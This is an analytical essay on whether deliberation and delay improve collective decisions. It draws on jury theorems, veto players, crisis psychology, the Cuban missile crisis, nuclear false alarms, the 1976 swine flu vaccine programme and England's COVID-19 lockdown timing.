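In these models, time brings new evidence and everyone sees it. In a real committee, members often begin with different evidence and hold discussions to share it. In his jury theorem, the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Discussion can make each voter better informed but less independent, so it may make the majority more or less likely to be right.

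*Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) models discussion as an exchange in which members share some of their evidence and absorb some of what others share. It proves one jury theorem for votes before discussion and another for votes after it. The theorems set an upper limit on a group's accuracy and suggest that this limit is easier to reach after discussion. Discussion can reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from evidence that some members have but the vote doesn't use properly. A larger group may help with the rest, which comes from evidence that no member has.

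A vote can misuse the group's evidence in three ways. It overcounts evidence that many members share, because one fact moves many votes. It gives a well-informed member no more weight than a poorly informed one. And it misses conclusions that require combining different members' evidence. For example, one engineer may know which valve a plant uses and another may know that the manufacturer has recalled that valve, but neither will vote to shut the plant until they talk.

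Discussion reliably reduces the second and third problems, but it can make overcounting worse. Suppose five inspectors each have a different clue, and each clue has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer. If they vote without talking, the majority is right 84% of the time. Now suppose they meet and all learn one inspector's vivid clue, while the other four clues stay private. Any inspector whose own clue conflicts with the vivid one tosses a coin to decide how to vote. Each inspector is still right 70% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls to 73% because the vivid clue now influences all five votes. Sharing every clue would only have restored the original 84%.

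Dietrich and Spiekermann find four situations in which discussion lowers the majority's accuracy:

- Members begin with entirely separate evidence.
- They are very bad at sharing evidence but very good at absorbing it.
- Some evidence is much easier to share than the rest.
- Some evidence is much easier to absorb than the rest.

Overcounting is the cause in all four cases. The recommended remedy is discussion in which members share a lot and no piece of evidence gets special treatment, though some members may reasonably speak more than others. A parliamentary debate on an unfamiliar danger could easily fall short of this if one striking story is easier to repeat than a technical argument. The model assumes that members vote for what they believe is right and ignores reasons to withhold evidence, so it may make debates between rivals look better than they are.

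### Veto players

Most governments need the agreement of several bodies, each with its own voting rule, to change policy. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree to the change. This power can come from the constitution, as with a president or a second chamber, or from the party system, as with a coalition partner that can bring the government down. Policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move further apart. Analysts don't count a player whose preferences always fall within the range of another's, because that player adds no further obstacle.

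Whether extra veto players improve decisions depends on why they reject proposals. The table compares two invented systems. In the first, each player judges proposals on their merits, approving 90% of good ones and 50% of bad ones. In the second, each player approves 80% of proposals, good or bad, for reasons unrelated to quality, such as what it can extract in return. In both systems, the players decide independently.

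| Veto players | Good proposals that pass, if judged on merit | Bad proposals that pass, if judged on merit | All proposals that pass, if judged on other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 73% | 13% | 51% |
| 6 | 53% | 2% | 26% |

In the first system, six veto players stop nearly every bad proposal but also almost half of the good ones. In the second, they block good and bad proposals at the same rate. If supporters can try again each month with the same odds, a needed measure takes 1.25 months on average to get past one such player and almost four months to get past six, and nobody learns anything about the measure in that time. Veto players also slow the repeal of measures that turn out badly, so a system with many of them may keep its mistakes longer.

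### Four governments in the 1997 financial crisis

MacIntyre (2001), in *Institutions and Investors*, used Tsebelis's framework to explain why the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 hurt some countries more than others. He argues that investors want governments to keep their promises, which is easier when many players can block a reversal, but also to adapt, which is easier when few can. Too many veto players produce rigidity, where a government can't make the changes it wants, and too few produce volatility, where it swings from one policy to another. MacIntyre therefore expects the risk to investors to follow a U-shaped curve, lowest at a moderate number of veto players.

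| Country | Veto players | Policy problem | Loss of investment | Short-term debt above reserves, 1996 | Private credit above 100% of GDP, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 1 (the president) | Severe volatility | Worst | Yes | No |
| Malaysia | 1 (the ruling coalition) | Volatility | Severe | No | Yes |
| Philippines | 3 | Neither extreme | Mildest | No | No |
| Thailand | At least 6 | Rigidity | Severe | Yes | Yes |

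Thailand is an example of this rigidity. Its prime minister, Chavalit Yongchaiyudh, led a coalition of parties that competed over public spending for their supporters, and any partner could threaten to leave. His finance minister, Amnuay Virawan, won an early round of budget cuts. As conditions worsened in 1997, he sought more, but these cuts threatened road and other infrastructure projects that coalition members valued, and their opposition contributed to his fall.

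Many people also had doubts about the country's 91 finance companies, which earlier governments had failed to deal with. In March 1997, Amnuay and the head of the central bank suspended trading in financial shares and gave ten of the weakest companies sixty days to raise capital. Financial shares fell heavily when trading resumed. The government abandoned the currency's fixed exchange rate on 2 July and was out of office by November. MacIntyre puts more blame on the coalition's structure than on Chavalit, because earlier Thai governments had suffered from the same divisions.

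This account makes it plausible that Thailand lost valuable time because of its veto players, but the evidence for the U-shaped curve is much weaker. Even if the severity of the slump were unrelated to veto players, four countries ordered along the scale would form such a curve one time in four, with the least damage at one of the two middle positions and losses rising steadily on either side. The order also depends on judgement. Indonesia and Malaysia each had one veto player, but MacIntyre ranks Indonesia as more centralised because its veto player was one man, Suharto, rather than a party leadership. In the Philippines, the Supreme Court sometimes acted as a fourth veto player. *The Asian Economic Crisis and Bureaucratic Development* (2007) adapts the same framework to include the bureaucracy as a formal actor, which could change the counts again.

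MacIntyre argues that the countries' starting conditions did not predict the outcomes. The magazine *Euromoney* had rated the Philippines the worst credit risk of the four in 1996, yet it suffered least. But in his own data, shown in the last two columns of the table, each of the three countries that suffered more had short-term foreign debt larger than its reserves or private credit larger than its economy, and the Philippines had neither. With four cases, this financial explanation fits about as well as the political one, and MacIntyre himself writes that "nothing can be strongly demonstrated here". He also measures the outcome by investment, which depends on investors' confidence as well as on the quality of the government's decisions.

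### Informal relations in international organisations

International organisations often need the consent of many member states, but their response speeds vary much more than a simple count of veto players would suggest. Global Observatory's *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (2014) introduces research by the political scientist Heidi Hardt on why some organisations respond to conflicts faster than others. Some responses take a year or more, according to the article.

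For *Time to React*, Hardt (2014) interviewed decision-makers at the African Union, the European Union, the Organization of American States and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The book attributes differences in the organizations' speed to institutional culture, particularly informal norms and relations among the people involved. Personal relations could plausibly save time, even with the same number of governments holding a veto, because diplomats who trust one another can discover objections and settle them before a formal meeting.

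Interviews are a good way to learn how officials reach agreement, but officials may overrate the importance of their own relationships, and the four organisations differ in many other ways. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* argues that researchers lack effective tools for comparing speeds. It proposes measuring separately how long an organisation takes to recognise a crisis, decide on measures and implement them, and applies this method to the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Informal relations seem most likely to shorten the decision stage, and would help less when an organisation is short of troops or aircraft.

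Some organisations have tried to save time through formal rapid response mechanisms. Eijking (2026) argues in *Time frames* that these speed up monitoring and reaction by relying on standard procedures, large uniform datasets and in-house experts. They also reduce consultation and argument among different experts, which can remove a check on overconfidence. Skipping an outside expert who might have found an error reduces accuracy, unlike settling a procedural objection by phone.

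### Deliberation and mere delay

Elapsed time alone does not show how long an institution spent learning and how long it spent waiting. *Cloturing Deliberation* (Anesi and Safronov, 2020) models a committee that does both while considering a reform that may be good or bad. Each round of deliberation may bring proof that the reform is good. Before a final vote, the committee must agree to end debate, a step known as cloture. If the session ends first, the reform fails. In the US Senate, cloture on a bill takes three-fifths of the whole chamber.

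Suppose the session has ten rounds and proof that the reform is good arrives in the second. Members who dislike even a good reform now have a reason to block cloture until the session ends, provided that they have enough votes and the delay doesn't hurt them too much. All members, including the reform's supporters, would be better off dropping the reform at once than after an eight-round filibuster. But the opponents can't safely allow a vote, because the supporters would win it.

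The threat of obstruction can also end learning early. After several rounds without good news, members may stop investigating because they expect opponents to block the reform even if proof arrives later. Anesi and Safronov find that allowing more coalitions to end debate makes filibusters less likely. But this may not shorten deliberation, and changes intended to shorten it can make it longer.

Queues waste time without anyone intending it, as when a finished bill waits for a place on the parliamentary timetable. Bargaining is harder to classify because only some of it informs the decision. A coalition partner who explains that a measure would bankrupt hospitals in its region teaches the others about the measure's effects, while one who holds out for an unrelated bridge reveals only what it wants in return for its support. Agreeing to the bridge may still win support that the measure needs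 to survive, which can make the decision more legitimate but not more accurate. Any delay can be judged by whether it brought evidence or arguments that could have changed the choice while the people deciding were still able to use them.

In the first case of the earlier model of the best time to decide, each month of delay adds 1 to the expected loss, and the total after six months of deliberation is 8. Another six months in a queue raise the total to 14 without reducing the chance of error. If each month of delay adds 10, the same queue adds 60.

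If the danger is growing, a queue also shortens the best deliberation time. In the earlier example, where the harm doubles about every six weeks, the best time was three months. If officials know that their decision will then wait two months for a vote, they should deliberate for only two months, because the harm will keep growing during the wait. This raises their chance of choosing wrongly from about 9% to 15%. Without the queue, they could deliberate for a month longer and still act a month sooner.

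## Whether haste makes decisions worse

An institution that takes years to respond can still choose in a hurry, because queues and bargaining use up the time its members need to think. In the model of the best time to decide, haste does harm only because the decider commits with less evidence. Psychologists have also studied whether time pressure makes people worse at using the evidence they already have. If it does, rushed decisions are worse than the model predicts, but a government might also be able to limit the damage without taking more time.

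### Time pressure and stress

In *Crisis Management*, Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) reviewed more than a hundred psychological and sociological studies for the US Defense Department. They concluded that people who feel pressed for time consider fewer alternatives, are more likely to decide before they have to, and choose wrongly more often. By deciding early, people may waste some of the little time they have. However, the review's standard for a well-supported finding was fairly low. Two sound studies were enough, and if nobody had studied actual decisions, the finding only had to seem applicable to them.

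Moderate stress can improve decision-making. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, describes the usual finding as an inverted U, in which performance improves as stress rises from a low level and worsens once stress becomes acute. The turning point differs between people and tasks, and Shapiro and Gilbert note that research had not settled where it lies. George also warns that most of the experiments used students, often working alone on simpler problems than a cabinet faces.

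Under acute stress, people tend to fall back on solutions that worked before, ignore side effects and long-term consequences, and reject information that challenges their beliefs. They may also think they have no choices left and that only their opponent can prevent a disaster. The political scientist Ole Holsti, whose work George summarises, found several of these patterns among European leaders in the weeks before the First World War.

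Time also lets leaders recover from a bad first reaction. When Chinese troops entered the Korean War in 1950, President Harry Truman impulsively blamed his Republican opponents before settling down to deal with the crisis. A leader who has to respond at once may never get past the first reaction. But leaders can also rush when they don't have to. George describes people who relieve the strain of a hard choice by emphasizing the merits of one option and the faults of the others, then commit while they could still get more advice.

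The effects of haste are hard to separate from those of the conditions that usually come with it. Hermann's *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* defines a crisis as a situation that threatens important goals, leaves little time to respond and takes the decision-makers by surprise. When leaders choose badly in a crisis, fear or lack of preparation may be as much to blame as lack of time.

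### Scoring decisions in real crises

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined how US presidents and their advisers handled 19 crises between 1947 and 1973. They looked for seven symptoms of defective decision-making:

- overlooking alternatives
- overlooking objectives
- failing to examine the risks of the preferred choice
- searching poorly for information
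- interpreting information with a bias
- failing to reconsider rejected alternatives
- failing to plan for implementation and setbacks

Outside experts rated how each crisis affected US interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse on both measures.

This result fits the idea that careful decisions turn out better, but there are other possible explanations. A confusing crisis with no good options could produce both a muddled process and a bad outcome. Writers who know that a decision ended badly may also be more likely to describe it as careless. And the number of symptoms doesn't measure haste, since advisers can meet for a month without considering a second alternative, or consider one in the first ten minutes if a good chair asks for it.

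Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, reexamined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the best documented of the 19 cases. He found that Herek and colleagues had relied on sources that looked incomplete in light of new evidence, and he questioned their criteria for a good process. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2021), transcripts of President John F. Kennedy's secret recordings came out gradually between the 1980s and 2004, long after the first memoirs. If the coding of the best-documented case was unreliable, the coding of the other 18 may be too. But correcting one case wouldn't necessarily remove a pattern across all 19.

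Later cases give the pattern some support. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993 and asked 21 foreign policy experts to rate the outcomes. They found that a group's structure and its handling of information were both related to how well its decisions turned out. Situational factors, including stress and time constraints, mattered very little for either the outcomes or the handling of information.

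An earlier study of the original 19 crises by the same two researchers, *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), traced faulty decisions to habits that a group has before the crisis begins, such as leaders not staying impartial, a lack of methodical procedures and pressure on members to agree. Poor decisions in a crisis may therefore result more from how a government normally works than from the shortage of time.

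The 2002 result is the most direct evidence against the view that haste makes decisions worse, but it doesn't show that haste is harmless. At the usual standard of significance, a study of 31 cases would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about six times in ten. Most foreign policy decisions also allow days or weeks, so the study provides little evidence about decisions that leaders must make in ten minutes. A group with five minutes may be unable to follow the good habits that might protect it if it had five days.

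Other research suggests that critical discussion can weaken as a deadline approaches. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews research on groupthink, Irving Janis's term for the way members of a close group may put agreement ahead of critical thought. In one of the studies, Esser and Lindoerfer coded statements from the official investigation into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. During the 24 hours before the launch, which NASA could have postponed, evidence of groupthink increased relative to evidence against it and remained higher. In another study, Hensley and Griffin proposed adding the failure to extend a deadline to the symptoms of poor decision-making.

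### Fast and slow computer companies

Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied eight microcomputer companies and found no support for what researchers on organisations had often assumed, that fast decisions require little information, few alternatives, a powerful boss and little conflict. Her team interviewed every member of each company's top management in 1984 and 1985 and reconstructed ten major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product or form an alliance.

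| Company | Months to decide | Alternatives | Weekly operations meetings | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zap | 3 | 4 | 3 | Sales up 50% |
| Forefront | 2 | 3 | 2 | Went public |
| Promise | 4 | 3 | 2 | Sales up 500%, smaller losses |
| Triumph | 1.5 and 1.5 | 4 and 2 | 3 | Sales up 50%, broke even |
| Omicron | 12 and 6 | 2 and 2 | 2 | New chief executive, sales up 50% |
| Neutron | 12 | 2 | 1 | Bankrupt |
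| Alpha | 12 | 2 | 1 | Sales down 1%, returned to profit |
| Presidential | 18 | 2 | 0 | Sales down 30% |

The fast teams used at least as much information as the slow ones, but of a different kind. They followed cash, orders and engineering schedules daily or weekly, so they already knew the state of the company when a choice came up. Omicron's managers, by contrast, spent about six months forecasting technical trends, which didn't help them decide quickly.

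The fast teams also compared several alternatives at once. Zap needed money and negotiated with several possible partners while preparing bank loans and a public share offering. When its preferred partner withdrew, its president quickly made a deal with the next one. Presidential spent nine months on one product option and, when that fell through, spent another five months looking for a new one.

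A longer list of options can lead to a better choice. If the value of each option is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, a single option is worth 50 on average, the best of two is worth 67, and the best of four is worth 80. These figures assume that the team can tell which option is best, so the gain is smaller when a hurried comparison is unreliable. A team that spends a year studying its only option gets none of this gain.

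Concentrating power didn't reliably save time, since some autocratic chief executives were fast and others were slow. The companies that took longest to decide also made some of the most hurried choices. Alpha's chief executive worked alone on one product for almost a year, and when he finally presented it, his whole team opposed it. With the annual meeting less than a month away, he consulted no one and chose a different product that nobody had seriously analysed. Omicron's chief executive, under pressure from the board, picked a strategy he had never discussed within the company.

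The fast teams settled disagreements using what one executive called "consensus with qualification". Everyone discussed the decision and tried to agree. If they couldn't, the chief executive chose, often together with the manager responsible for that area. Another company, Presidential, waited for full agreement, which gave every executive a veto. It reached a decision only after several opponents had left.

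Eisenhardt calls the link between speed and performance tenuous and warns that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive might be fatal. She derived her conclusions from the same eight companies she used to illustrate them, so the study isn't an independent test. Healthy companies may decide faster because they find it easier to agree. All eight were in a market where a late product could bankrupt its maker, which made delay unusually expensive. A company can also abandon a bad product, and even its bankruptcy is a small loss compared with a global catastrophe. The study does show that teams can decide quickly and still compare alternatives carefully, at least if they prepare in advance.

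### The Cuban missile crisis

On 15 October 1962, US analysts studying aerial photographs found that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, the United States could have launched about 3,000 nuclear weapons in its first salvo and the Soviet Union about 250. Kennedy met in secret with a group of advisers, later known as ExComm, and their preferred response changed over the following days.

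| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 October | Kennedy and most of his advisers expect to bomb the missile sites. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara suggests a blockade that evening. |
| 17 October | George Ball of the State Department argues against a surprise attack. |
| 18 October | Opinion moves towards a blockade, as Kennedy notes in a recording that night. |
| 19 October | The military chiefs press Kennedy for an air strike. His advisers split into groups, write rival plans and criticise each other's work. |
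| 20 October | Kennedy chooses a blockade and keeps an air strike in reserve. |
| 21 October | The general who would command the strike tells Kennedy that it might not destroy every missile. |
| 22 October | Kennedy announces the blockade, which he calls a quarantine. |

In his memoir *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, judged that the group would have taken a very different and much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours. This is a participant's guess about something that never happened, and he had reasons to present the group in a good light. But the recordings partly support him. On the first day, the president said that the United States would certainly take out the missiles, and Robert Kennedy himself wondered aloud about finding a pretext for an invasion.

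Taking a week to decide was risky because each day of delay made an air strike more dangerous. The Americans wanted to act before the missiles were ready to fire, but *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Welch and Blight, 1987) recounts that the CIA reported on 19 October that two sites were already operational. Kennedy could take this time partly because the discussions were secret. He kept to much of his public schedule, so the Soviet government didn't know that the Americans had found the missiles, and he faced no public pressure to respond.

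The week of discussion didn't uncover everything that mattered. Decades later, Soviet officials disclosed that there had been about 40,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, along with battlefield nuclear weapons. An air strike followed by an invasion might have started a nuclear war. The blockade was safer because it let Kennedy change course if he had misunderstood the situation, an advantage its supporters couldn't fully appreciate at the time.

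Janis regarded ExComm as a model of good group decision-making, but others disagree. Clark McCauley, whose analysis Esser summarises, divides the episode into two decisions. The group quickly agreed, with signs of groupthink, that it needed a tough military response, then deliberated carefully about which one. *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a conference paper, argues that faulty premises guided the group throughout. There was little sympathy for trading the Cuban missiles for American ones in Turkey. When Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, proposed such concessions on 20 October, other advisers attacked him.

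A week later, something close to that trade helped end the crisis. On 27 October, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey, and a Soviet crew shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba. The advisers had earlier agreed to attack an anti-aircraft site if this happened, but Kennedy held back. By that evening, he had offered a public promise not to invade Cuba, and his brother had privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would soon be removed. Khrushchev accepted the next morning.

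The Americans therefore made one of their most important decisions in less than a day. But they had been studying the problem for eleven days, and they knew the alternatives and each other's objections. This earlier deliberation made the quick decision possible, much as regular meetings made quick decisions possible at Eisenhardt's fast companies.

### False alarms with minutes to decide

A missile launched from the Soviet Union could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. After officers had detected and assessed an attack, a president might have only a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

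On 9 November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack entered the live computers at NORAD, the US and Canadian air defence command. Screens there, at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US nuclear bomber force showed a massive launch. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Within about six minutes, officers had checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing.

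On 3 June 1980, screens at the US Strategic Air Command's headquarters showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. The missile counts kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the sensors showed no attack. Engineers later traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip.

In his memoir *From the Shadows*, the former CIA director Robert Gates describes how one of these alarms reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. A military aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning Carter when the aide called a third time and said the other warning systems had detected nothing. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

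The Soviet system also failed. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite network reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. He reported a false alarm while still unsure that it was one. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

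A few minutes was too little time to invent a third option or consult an ally, but it was enough to check an independent source, which can be extremely valuable. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. When the system reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1%, because false alarms are much more common than attacks. That chance rises to 91% if a second, independent and equally good system confirms the report, and falls to about 1 in 10,000 if the second system detects nothing.

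The calculation depends on the two systems being independent. In 1979, screens in several places agreed because they were all showing the same false data. An officer who counted each screen as separate evidence would have been badly misled, just as the five inspectors who all learned one vivid clue were. The satellites and radars were an independent check because the simulated attack did not affect what they detected.

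These incidents offer limited reassurance. People caught all three errors, but if they had missed one, there might be nobody left to study it. Relative calm in 1979 and 1980 also helped officers. During a severe crisis, they would have had more reason to believe the screens. George notes that organisations with little time are more likely to apply prepared plans mechanically, even when the situation differs from the one they planned for. Hermann suggests that when leaders expect a threat and have little time, their response may be almost a reflex. Preparation allowed Zap to switch partners quickly, but a prepared plan for nuclear retaliation could make it easier to act on a mistake.

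Governments partly create the deadline themselves. A government whose missiles sit in known, vulnerable silos may feel it has to fire them before they are destroyed. One with missiles on hidden submarines can wait, because it could still retaliate after an attack. In the earlier models' terms, waiting past the deadline does it much less harm, so it has less reason to act on weak evidence.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

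In February 1976, an army recruit died of influenza at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Laboratories identified a swine flu virus that scientists thought was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Tests showed that it had infected more than 200 soldiers at the base. Nobody found it spreading anywhere else, but health officials feared that it would return in the autumn.

An expert advisory committee discussed the virus on 10 March. Three days later, David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, completed a memo recommending a national programme. On 24 March, about six weeks after the laboratories identified the virus, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. He asked Congress for $135 million.

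Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reviewed the programme for the health department in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). One of their main criticisms was that officials had decided more than they needed to at that stage. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and needed an early order to have enough doses by autumn. The decision to produce it was therefore urgent, but the decision to vaccinate more than 200 million people could have waited several months. By announcing both together, Ford turned a reasonable precaution into a public commitment that was hard to abandon.

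At least one member of the advisory committee, Russell Alexander, preferred to stockpile the vaccine until there was more evidence that the virus was spreading. Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that flu might spread too fast for a later campaign to catch up. This was a serious argument, but whether it favors immediate vaccination depends partly on the probability of a pandemic. Suppose, as an invented example, that vaccinating everyone costs 50, including side effects. If officials wait and a pandemic begins, the late start allows 1,000 of harm that earlier vaccination would have prevented, and vaccination still costs 50. With a pandemic probability of p, the expected cost of waiting is 1,050p, so waiting is better when p is below about 5%.

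Immediate vaccination would therefore be right at a probability of 10% and wrong at 1%. Officials couldn't know the probability precisely in March, but they could expect to learn more. The southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak of the Fort Dix virus, which should have lowered their estimate before the first injections. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised the officials for not saying in advance what evidence would lead them to stop or to keep the vaccine in storage.

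Before his announcement, Ford met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two main polio vaccines. He asked whether anyone disagreed and offered to speak privately with anyone who had doubts, but nobody came forward. By then, the officials had already agreed on a recommendation, and a scientist with reservations would have had to challenge it in front of the president. Sabin later argued publicly for stockpiling.

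Problems that a slower review might have found appeared one by one. Trials showed that a single dose gave children too little protection. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against injury claims, and the programme stalled until August, when Congress made the government responsible for such claims. Vaccinations began on 1 October, more than six months after Ford's announcement. The quick decision saved much less time than it seemed to, because the unsolved problems came up during implementation.

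More than 40 million people received the vaccine in about ten weeks, but the feared pandemic did not occur. Doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases in all. About 30 vaccinated people with the syndrome died.

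If a severe pandemic had arrived, a risk of 1 in 100,000 would have been small compared with the lives saved, and people might now praise Ford for acting in time. Neustadt and Fineberg's criticism would still hold, because it applies to what the officials could have known and done in March. They could have ordered the vaccine just as quickly and set a later date for deciding whether to use it.

### Which parts of haste do the damage

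Haste is most harmful when it leaves decision-makers with too few options, discourages dissent or removes the chance to revise. Deciding quickly does not automatically cause any of these problems. Zap compared four alternatives in three months, while Alpha spent most of a year on one. Decision-makers can also preserve the chance to revise a decision by setting a date to review it, which takes almost no time.

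Dissent is harder to protect, because an invitation to speak may not be enough. Ford asked for objections after his officials had settled on a plan. Kennedy's advisers had to write competing plans and criticise each other's, which made disagreement part of their job. If five advisers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, the chance that the leader hears about it is 83% if they all speak freely, but 30% if only the leader's favourite does.

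In the earlier model, choosing at once gave an expected loss of 40. If considering more options and allowing open dissent cut the chance of error from 40% to 30%, the loss falls to 30. If the government can instead undo its mistakes, as when regulators repeal the bad rule in the earlier example, the loss falls to 8. A provisional decision can therefore be better than a more accurate one that nobody can undo.

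This helps with a vaccine programme or a blockade, which a government can stop, but not with a nuclear launch, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. When a decision is both urgent and irreversible, protection has to come from independent checks prepared in advance or arrangements that give decision-makers more time.

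## What late action cost in the COVID-19 pandemic

Unlike American health officials in 1976, who acted early against a flu pandemic that never came, most governments in early 2020 acted late against a coronavirus that was already spreading. Dozens of countries faced the virus within a few weeks of one another and kept dated records of their responses, so researchers can estimate the harm caused by delay better than they can for most other global dangers.

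### Why a week mattered so much

As long as each infected person infects more than one other on average, an epidemic grows by a roughly constant proportion each day. If infections double every 3.5 days, a government that acts a week late faces four times as many infections. A two-week delay means 16 times as many, and a three-week delay means 64 times as many.

Sir Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the country had 590 reported cases and 10 deaths around 12 March 2020. He thought people had been unable to grasp how fast exponential growth would turn such small numbers into very large ones. If cases doubled every 3.5 days, 590 would become about 9,400 in two weeks and 151,000 in four.

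Infections also fall much more slowly than they rise. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) fitted growth rates to England's confirmed cases from March to June 2020. Cases grew by about 21% a day at first and by 6% a day under voluntary social distancing, then shrank by about 4% a day under lockdown. At those rates, undoing one day of early growth takes almost five days of lockdown.

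In simulations by Arnold and colleagues, starting both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Someone who cares mainly about schools, businesses and civil liberties would therefore also have reason to want early action, at least if the government is going to lock down eventually.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

On 16 March 2020, the UK government advised people to avoid social contact and to isolate if anyone in their household had symptoms. It announced a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The public inquiry into the pandemic, chaired by the former judge Baroness Heather Hallett, published its second report in November 2025. In her statement on the findings, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett summed up the response as "too little, too late". She said the evidence suggested that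 locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000.

The estimate comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) at Imperial College London. They built a model in which simulated people move from susceptible to infected to recovered or dead, with care homes and hospitals modelled separately. They fitted it to deaths, hospital admissions, tests and antibody surveys in each of England's seven health service regions. Once the model reproduced the real epidemic, they reran it with different lockdown dates.

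| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in England by 1 July | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Delaying the lockdown by another week would have caused about 84,000 more deaths, over three times as many as an earlier start would have prevented. The end date mattered much less. Extending the lockdown by two weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December.

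If infections were doubling twice a week, acting a week earlier should have cut deaths by 75%, but the modelled reduction was closer to half. Voluntary distancing in the week before lockdown does not explain the difference, because the researchers moved the voluntary measures a week earlier along with the lockdown, which removes a week of the fastest growth. Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, told the UK's statistics regulator that they had moved both, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*.

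Care homes are a better explanation. They accounted for an estimated 28% of deaths in the first wave, and Knock and colleagues found that infections there kept rising after the lockdown began. Staff cannot keep their distance from residents, so an outbreak inside a home is hard to stop. If deaths elsewhere had fallen by 75% and care home deaths had not fallen, the total would have fallen by 54%. Care homes could therefore account for most of the gap, but not all of it.

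The simpler model used by Arnold and colleagues makes no such distinction. It assumes that deaths fall in proportion to cases, and it gives a 74% reduction, or about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. Both teams found that a week made a large difference, but their estimates of its size differ considerably.

### Lockdown and voluntary change

The illustrative calculation below uses the same growth rates to give a rough estimate of what each measure contributed. It assumes that each measure would have had the same effect a week earlier.

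| What happens a week earlier | Reduction in confirmed cases by 1 June |
|---|---|
| Lockdown only | 38% |
| Voluntary measures only | 58% |
| Both | 73% |

The milder step makes the bigger difference because it ends the period when cases grow by 21% a day. This fits Hallett's view that the government's worst delay came before anyone was discussing a lockdown. She argues that if the measures of 16 March had begun sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter and "conceivably" unnecessary. These growth rates give less support to the idea that a lockdown could have been avoided, since cases were still doubling about every 12 days under voluntary measures. Starting those measures sooner would still have given the government time to expand testing and see whether the restrictions were working.

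The assumption that people would have responded just as strongly a week earlier is doubtful, because fewer deaths in the news gave them less reason to be frightened. Critics of the Inquiry argue that frightened people stay at home with or without a legal order, so studies may credit the lockdown with what people did voluntarily. An article in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. The article calls the idea that one more week of lockdown could have almost halved England's deaths "simply not credible".

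The English data partly support the critics. More than half of the slowdown in growth came before the lockdown had a visible effect. The slowdown appeared in case counts only three to six days after the voluntary measures began. Symptoms take about five days to appear and testing adds further delay, so some people had probably changed their behaviour before the government asked them to. But voluntary change slowed the epidemic without reversing it, and Knock and colleagues found that only national lockdowns consistently brought the average number of people infected by each case below one. An average across many lockdowns also combines early and late ones, so it doesn't show what an earlier start would have done in a country where cases were doubling twice a week.

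The critics' argument is stronger against legal orders than against acting quickly, because even if they are right about the orders, a delay in warning the public could still have caused many deaths.

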